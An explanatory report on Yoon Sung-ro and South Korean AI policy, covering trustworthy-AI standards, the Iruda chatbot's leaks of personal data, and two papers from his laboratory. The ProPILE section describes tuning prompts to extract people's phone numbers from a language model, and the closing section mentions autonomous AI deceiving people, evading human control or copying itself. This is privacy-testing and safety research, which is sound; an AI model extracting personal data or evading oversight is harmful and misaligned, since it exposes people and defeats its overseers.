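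Yoon named two obstacles, and the first was dexterity. He said in September 2025 that people use up to 30% of their brain power to control their hands, and that no robot could yet perform complex surgery or play the guitar with flair. Mechanical engineers had told him that robotic hands as good as human ones would take some time. The field changes quickly, so his assessment may be out of date. Surgery and guitar playing are also demanding tests. Packing parts into boxes takes much less skill, so factories can use robots long before robots have human-like hands.

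The other obstacle was tacit knowledge, the part of a skill that workers cannot easily put into words. Yoon quoted the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that we know more than we can tell. South Korea is ageing quickly and many skilled workers are retiring, so he called it a "critical need" to extract what they know and build it into AI. He said his laboratory's work with companies was already raising productivity and cutting costs on some production floors, but he did not name the companies or give figures.

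Yoon divided knowledge into three layers, which he called explicit knowledge ("what"), know-how ("how") and tacit knowledge ("why"). Polanyi, by contrast, considered know-how such as riding a bicycle to be tacit. The difference matters in practice because engineers can learn a worker's unwritten reasons through an interview, but they have to record the work itself to capture a skill that the worker cannot describe.

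He did not explain his laboratory's method. For a welder in a shipyard, the job might go like this:

1. Engineers fit the torch with sensors and a camera. They record its angle and speed, the electric current and the pool of molten metal while several experienced welders join plates of different thickness.
2. Inspectors scan each weld for cracks and trapped gas, and the engineers match every fault to the seconds of recording in which it formed.
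3. The engineers replay moments when a welder slowed down or changed the angle, and ask what the welder had noticed and feared would happen.
4. They train a model to predict, from the picture and the sensor readings, what an expert would do next and whether the weld will pass inspection.
5. They test the model on plates and welders it has not met before, and vary one condition at a time to check whether the welders' explanations are right.
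6. Apprentices use the model as an adviser, and a welding robot uses it on simple joints while a person watches.

The third and fifth steps supply the "why". Without them, the model might copy a habit that has nothing to do with good welds. Rare faults would still be difficult, since even a year of recordings may contain only a few. But the project would not have to wait for better robot hands, because the model could advise a person from the start.

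Getting the recordings may be harder than training the model, because a shipyard's methods are trade secrets and a welder may not want to train a replacement. Ko Byung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, told Kim Dong-won that the state should draw up standard contracts and security systems so that smaller manufacturers could share data without revealing secrets. Ko agrees with Yoon that South Korea should use its know-how in chips, cars, ships and batteries to gain an advantage in AI. He wants universities and manufacturers to test models on real production lines.

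Yoon's university, Seoul National University, stood to gain from this strategy. At the same symposium, the lawmaker Choi Hyung-du said that the state would put about 1 trillion won into physical AI over the coming years, with more than 10% going to the university's research teams. The Korea Times (2025) reported that in November 2025 the university joined an industry ministry alliance to develop AI for humanoid robots, self-driving cars and factories. Yoon's argument may still be right, but published results from his factory projects would make it more convincing.

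He also counted science among the real-world uses of AI. He said his laboratory had found a way to predict the properties of materials more than a thousand times faster than existing methods. He thought AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, were already speeding up research in companies and universities.

### AI for everyone

Yoon wanted AI to serve ordinary users as well as strengthen the country. At his first press conference in 2020, Bu reported, he said that AI "should not be a technology representing specific companies or classes" and that anyone who wanted it should be able to use it, like the internet. That November he said that all citizens needed to feel the benefits of the Fourth Industrial Revolution.

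Access to AI has since spread, though largely through specific companies. Yoon told the symposium that he had heard more than 6,000 people at his university were using the paid version of ChatGPT. He had asked it that morning what his talk should be about. Anyone with a browser can now use a capable model, which meets much of his aim. But a chatbot's maker can change its price or withdraw it, whereas no company owns the open standards that the internet runs on.

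Far fewer people can build AI than can use it. Yoon said his laboratory did little work on generating video because it had too few GPUs. His is a large group at the country's best-known university, so smaller universities and start-ups are likely to be worse off. Ko proposes that the government reserve some of its GPUs for them and publish the sharing rules early.

### Talent and education

Yoon said little about education policy in the talk. He praised his university's AI institute and its graduate school for AI, and said he looked forward to hearing the next speakers discuss its AI teaching. He described South Korea as "still hungry for new growth engines" and told the graduate students in the audience that they were the ones who could satisfy that hunger.

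Kim Sang-cheol said South Korea has 20,000 researchers and China more than 400,000, and argued that people matter more than GPUs. Three weeks before its agreement with OpenAI, Seoul National University signed one with Naver Cloud to research sovereign AI and train specialists, according to Asia Economy's *Naver Cloud and Seoul National University Join Forces for Sovereign AI*.

The 2027 budget includes money for talent, but Kim Kee-eung, who heads a national AI research hub, worries that the effort to catch up will leave too little for basic research and for the young people who do it. Ko suggests bringing retired AI specialists back as mentors for university and small-company projects, since new experts take years to train. Yoon also wanted to preserve expertise, by recording what factory workers know before they retire.

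## Trustworthy AI: government principles and laboratory methods

The South Korean government issued two documents on trustworthy AI while Yoon was chair: ethics standards in December 2020 and a strategy for applying them in May 2021. Trustworthy AI means AI that meets requirements such as safety, explainability, transparency, robustness and fairness. Ministries wrote both documents, so they aren't evidence of Yoon's own views. The main source for those is his 2025 talk. His laboratory has published methods for addressing two of the government's concerns, unexplained decisions and leaks of personal data.

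### The ethics standards of 2020

The science ministry released a draft on 27 November 2020, the day the committee hosted an international conference. After a public hearing on 7 December, the ministry and a government research institute settled the final text at the committee's plenary meeting on 23 December, according to the Ministry of Science and ICT's *인공지능(AI) 윤리기준 마련* (2020).

The standards are meant for everyone who makes or uses AI. They are based on three principles: AI should respect human dignity, serve the common good, and fulfill technology's proper purpose of helping people. The ten requirements are human rights, privacy, diversity, prevention of harm, public benefit, solidarity, data management, accountability, safety and transparency. For example, developers should build systems that do not endanger life or health.

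None of this was legally binding. In *A Tough Balancing Act*, a study of South Korean AI governance, Park, Cho and Lim (2024) found the principles conventional by international standards, though their open support for self-regulation and industry growth stood out. They call this a "promote-first, regulate-later approach" and trace it to policies older than Yoon's chairmanship. The approach resembles his locomotive argument, but that does not show that he shaped the principles. Moon's photograph *Minister Choi Ki-young and Chairman Yoon Sung-ro in Conversation* (2020) shows him with the science minister at the December meeting, but the caption quotes neither man.

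### The Iruda affair

The standards were first tested almost immediately, when the start-up ScatterLab launched Iruda (also written Lee Luda), a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old female student, in December 2020. A model chose Iruda's replies from a database of sentences that real women in their twenties had written, so a reply could reveal a real person's details to a stranger. Iruda attracted hundreds of thousands of users in less than a month. It also made hateful remarks about sexual minorities and disclosed personal data, and ScatterLab shut it down about a month after the launch.

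According to Park and colleagues, the privacy regulator fined ScatterLab in April 2021 for taking conversations from its other services without proper consent. The regulator refused to apply the research exception in the Data 3 Acts because ScatterLab had not done enough to hide people's identities, and because sending their sentences to the public was not scientific research.

The affair supports arguments both for and against Yoon's "try first" position. The regulator fined the company only after the leak. But it did so under existing privacy law, without an AI statute, and the company returned in October 2022 with a version that composes its own sentences.

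### The strategy of May 2021

In *신뢰할 수 있는 인공지능 실현 전략* (2021), the ministries put Iruda first among the incidents that had made a strategy necessary. They also used it to argue that small companies struggle to write and follow their own ethical rules, since ScatterLab had failed despite 5 billion won in investment from SoftBank. There were other reasons for the strategy, as the European Union had proposed its AI Act that April and South Korea's 2019 national AI strategy had already called for standards of trust.

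The ministries planned to help developers at three stages. A guidebook would list technical and ethical requirements during development, a verification scheme would test the finished product, and industry associations would certify products that passed. Certification was to be voluntary, though the government would consider running its own scheme for fields such as medicine and transport. The ministries planned to spend 45 billion won on explainability research and 20 billion on fairness research between 2022 and 2026.

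Verification would be stricter for riskier products. In an example with five safety checks, a self-driving car needed all five, while a chatbot needed only one, the exclusion of abnormal training data. These checks dealt with malfunctions, whereas the main faults of Iruda, a chatbot that helped to prompt the strategy, concerned privacy and bias.

The strategy created no legal duties, but it proposed requiring companies to tell people when a service uses high-risk AI. The AI Basic Act later required this for high-impact systems. The ministries left three rights for longer study: the right to refuse such a service, the right to receive an explanation and the right to object.

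The committee's role in the strategy is less certain than its role in the standards. *Yoon Seong-ro, Chair of the 4th Industrial Revolution Committee, Speaking* (Moon, 2021) records that Yoon addressed the committee's 22nd plenary meeting on 13 May 2021, the date on the strategy. The ministries probably presented the strategy there, but the caption does not mention it.

By November the science ministry had drafted the guidebook and an ethics checklist for companies. Jo (2021), in *Public Seminar Held on Ensuring Artificial Intelligence Reliability*, quoted ministry official Park Yoon-kyu as saying that "securing trust in AI must precede the development of the AI industry". That reverses "promote first", although the tools were still voluntary. Critics wanted more than tools, and 120 civic groups called in May 2021 for laws to protect safety and human rights.

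### The 2026 revision

The government replaced the standards in August 2026, this time under an article of the AI Basic Act. *대한민국 인공지능 윤리원칙* (2026) keeps human dignity and the common good as values and adds the sustainability of humanity. Seven principles replace the ten requirements: human-centredness, privacy, fairness and inclusiveness, accountability, safety, reliability and transparency. The principles still have no legal force. Under them, developers should set a minimum level of performance, keep a system within its permissions and, where necessary, give people a way to restrict or stop it.

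According to Money Today's *Government finalizes AI ethics principles* (2026), the ministry revised the text because generative AI had raised new problems, including copyright, surveillance at work and the use of AI in hiring. The new text also makes users responsible for not relying too much on AI.

### Yoon on ethics and bias

Near the end of his 2025 talk, Yoon said that his laboratory had published papers on speech and image synthesis, but that "many times we couldn't release the technology immediately because of the ethical issues". He did not name the work or the issues. The risk that people would use realistic synthetic voices and faces for fraud or deepfakes would be an obvious reason for delay.

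In his own laboratory, Yoon assessed the harm before releasing the technology, a more cautious approach than his 2020 remarks about CPR and broken ribs would suggest. The 2020 standards were meant to encourage this kind of self-regulation, but one group's restraint does not prevent another from publishing a similar method without waiting.

His example of bias was an image model that draws more men than women when a user asks for a "doctor". A developer has to choose a target before correcting this. Suppose 30% of a country's doctors are women and the model draws women 10% of the time. Raising the model's figure to 30% would make the pictures match the profession, while raising it to 50% would avoid suggesting that doctors are usually men.

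Yoon presented explainable AI, fairness research and related work as ways to overcome such problems. He said his laboratory was developing ways to remove bias and protect privacy while maintaining performance, but he gave no methods or results. He also mentioned combining explainable AI with brain scans to study how the brain responds to language, which is more a scientific use of explanation than a safeguard.

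### A classifier that reports what it cannot see

Many explanation methods examine a finished model and only approximate its reasons. A concept bottleneck model builds the explanation into the decision. It first predicts which human-readable features, or concepts, a picture contains, and then chooses an answer from those predictions:

ŷ = f(g(x))

Here x is the picture, g predicts its features, and f turns them into an answer, ŷ, such as a bird's species. A user can inspect the features, correct a wrong one and see whether the answer changes.

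An ordinary concept model scores a feature as present or absent even when the picture does not show whether it is there. The training data makes this worse, because researchers usually save labour by giving all pictures of one species the same feature labels. The model may then learn to predict a yellow belly in a photograph taken from behind.

Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Concept Bottleneck Models*, added a measure of uncertainty for each feature. Yoon is the last of the paper's five authors. Take a photograph in which grass hides a bird's legs, and the feature "leg colour: buff". Their model, ProbCBM, handles it as follows:

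1. A neural network represents the feature as a cloud of possible positions (a normal distribution) instead of a single point. A visible leg should give a small cloud and a hidden leg a large one.
2. Training has fixed two reference points, z⁺ for "present" and z⁻ for "absent". The program draws positions z from the cloud and gives each a probability, p = s(a(‖z − z⁻‖ − ‖z − z⁺‖)). The double bars measure distance, a is a positive number set in training, and s converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. The closer z is to z⁺, the higher the probability.
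3. The average of these probabilities is the chance that the legs are buff. The size of the cloud is the uncertainty.
4. The program combines the clouds for all the features and compares the result with a reference point for each species. Uncertainty about the legs therefore adds to the uncertainty about the species.

An example with invented numbers shows why the third step needs two results. The reference points are at +1 and −1 on a line, and a is 2. A clearly buff leg at 0.9 gets a probability of about 0.97. For the hidden leg, draws at −0.8, 0 and 0.8 get 0.04, 0.50 and 0.96, which average 0.50. A leg in plain view with an in-between colour might also get 0.50, but its cloud would be small. The hidden leg's cloud is large, so the user knows to look for a better photograph.

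The researchers tested the model on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 features such as wing colour. They compared it with an ordinary concept model and with a concept embedding model, which lets the features carry extra information to improve accuracy:

| Model | Features correct | Species correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary concept model | 95.6% | 70.8% |
| Concept embedding model | 95.4% | 75.9% |
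| ProbCBM | 95.6% | 71.8% |

ProbCBM's gain of one percentage point over the ordinary model is small, but its ability to report uncertainty without losing accuracy is more useful. When the researchers covered a square in the middle of each picture, ProbCBM's uncertainty rose in a larger share of cases than the other models' did. Pictures with higher uncertainty also had more errors. Correcting the most uncertain features first improved the species predictions faster than correcting features in random order, though the corrections came from the dataset's labels, and a real user would make some mistakes.

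This is only partly relevant to robustness, which the 2021 strategy defined as a system's ability to keep working as intended despite interference or extreme conditions. ProbCBM gives a useful warning when part of the picture is missing, but the test did not show that its answers stayed correct. Covering a square of the picture also differs from an attack, in which someone searches for the change most likely to fool the model.

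Later researchers have tried to fix the idea's weaknesses. In *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2024) modelled the links between features, so that correcting one feature also updates related ones. *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses language models to label the features, which saves human labour, and measures how reliable the labels are.

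*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) raises the more basic objection that standard training does not stop a feature's internal representation from carrying other information. The representation of "leg colour" might also encode the water behind the bird, and the model might use the water to identify a duck. The user would then see an explanation that mentioned the legs but not the water. The paper proposes an extra training term that penalises information unrelated to the feature. Kim, Jung and colleagues had themselves listed such leakage as an unsolved problem, so ProbCBM's explanations are better evidence of what the model found in a picture than of everything it used.

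### Testing a language model for personal data

Language models learn from large collections of web text, which contain names, addresses and phone numbers. *ProPILE* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2023) presents a way for people to test whether a model might reveal their own details. Yoon is one of the paper's two corresponding authors, and his co-authors include researchers at Naver.

The method relies on the fact that people know their own details. A woman who wants to check her phone number writes prompts containing her name, email address and home address, and asks the model for the number. If the service reveals how probable each piece of text is, she can multiply the probabilities of the pieces that make up her number:

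Pr(number | other details) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If the number has ten pieces and the model gives each a probability of 0.5, the probability of the full number is about 0.001, or about once in 1,000 attempts. She should also compare this with the probability of a stranger's number. A higher probability for her own suggests that the model links the number to her.

The researchers tested this on OPT-1.3B, a small language model whose training data included the Pile, a public collection of text. From the Pile, they extracted the names, phone numbers, email addresses and home addresses of 10,000 people, along with family relationships for 10,000 people and universities for 2,000. On average, the model gave the true detail a higher probability than a random one for every type of data, though the difference was not statistically significant for universities. When the prompt included a person's phone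 number as well as their name, the model produced the exact email address five times as often.

A second version of the test is for companies, which can see inside their models. The researchers used the details of 128 other people to tune 20 strings of numbers, which they placed in front of an ordinary prompt. This raised the share of phone numbers that the model reproduced exactly from 0.0047% with handwritten prompts to 1.3% (the paper also gives 1.5%). The tuning exposed data that was already in the model and that the handwritten prompts had mostly missed.

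These percentages do not apply to current commercial models, which differ in size, training data and safeguards. The researchers also collected their test data automatically, so some details may belong to the wrong person. The method has remained more useful than the percentages, and garak, a tool for testing language models, now includes ProPILE's prompts. Garak can raise false alarms, according to its documentation, because a model can produce a correct detail by coincidence.

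ProPILE's designers wanted to help ordinary people, but *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023) points out that they did not study what users needed or whether users could use the tool. The criticism is fair because few people know how to interpret a probability of one in a million, and many services do not show probabilities.

Personal data can also leak from what users type, which ProPILE does not measure. *PII-Bench* (2025) tests ways of masking personal data before a prompt reaches the model. *PANOPTICON* (Thornton, Pritom and Gupta, 2026) uses 67,718 prompts built from invented personal profiles to study how attackers might recover a prompt's contents. The risk of leaks from prompts grows as people give AI agents access to their email and accounts, and removing personal data from the training text would not prevent it.

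### What a test result leaves open

A test that finds no leaks puts a limit on the risk only for the kind of use the testers tried. Suppose 1,000 attempts to extract phone numbers all fail. If the true leak rate were 0.3%, this would still happen about one time in twenty, and 100,000 attempts by the public would produce about 300 leaks if their prompts resembled the testers'. Searching for better prompts can make the result much worse, as the jump from 1 in 21,000 to 1 in 77 shows.

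A model can be wrong even when its uncertainty is low, particularly on pictures unlike those it was trained on. Explanations have a similar limit, because an accurate account of a decision does not make the decision fair. If a bank discloses that its AI rejects applicants because of their postcode, the explanation helps them object, but somebody still has to decide whether the rule is acceptable.

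Meeting one requirement is also weak evidence that a system meets the others. A chatbot that never leaks a phone number may still give dangerous medical advice. A deployed system's safety also depends on what it can access, who uses it and whether anyone can stop it, and neither ProbCBM nor ProPILE measures these factors. Companies therefore also need trials under realistic conditions and monitoring after release, which the 2026 principles recommend.

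### Loss of control

Yoon did not mention loss of control or catastrophic risk in his 2025 talk, and none of his other known remarks deals with either. He may have discussed them elsewhere, and a short talk about industry and research is weak evidence of what he thinks about them.

South Korea had already opened a national AI Safety Institute in November 2024 to deal with misuse and loss of control, according to a headline on the news page of CTAI, a centre at Yoon's university that studies fairness, explainability and robustness. According to the explanatory notes to the 2026 ethics principles, more autonomous AI might deliberately deceive people, evade human control or copy itself. Developers are asked to prepare ways to prevent or limit such behaviour, but the notes do not explain how to tell whether a system is deceiving its testers.
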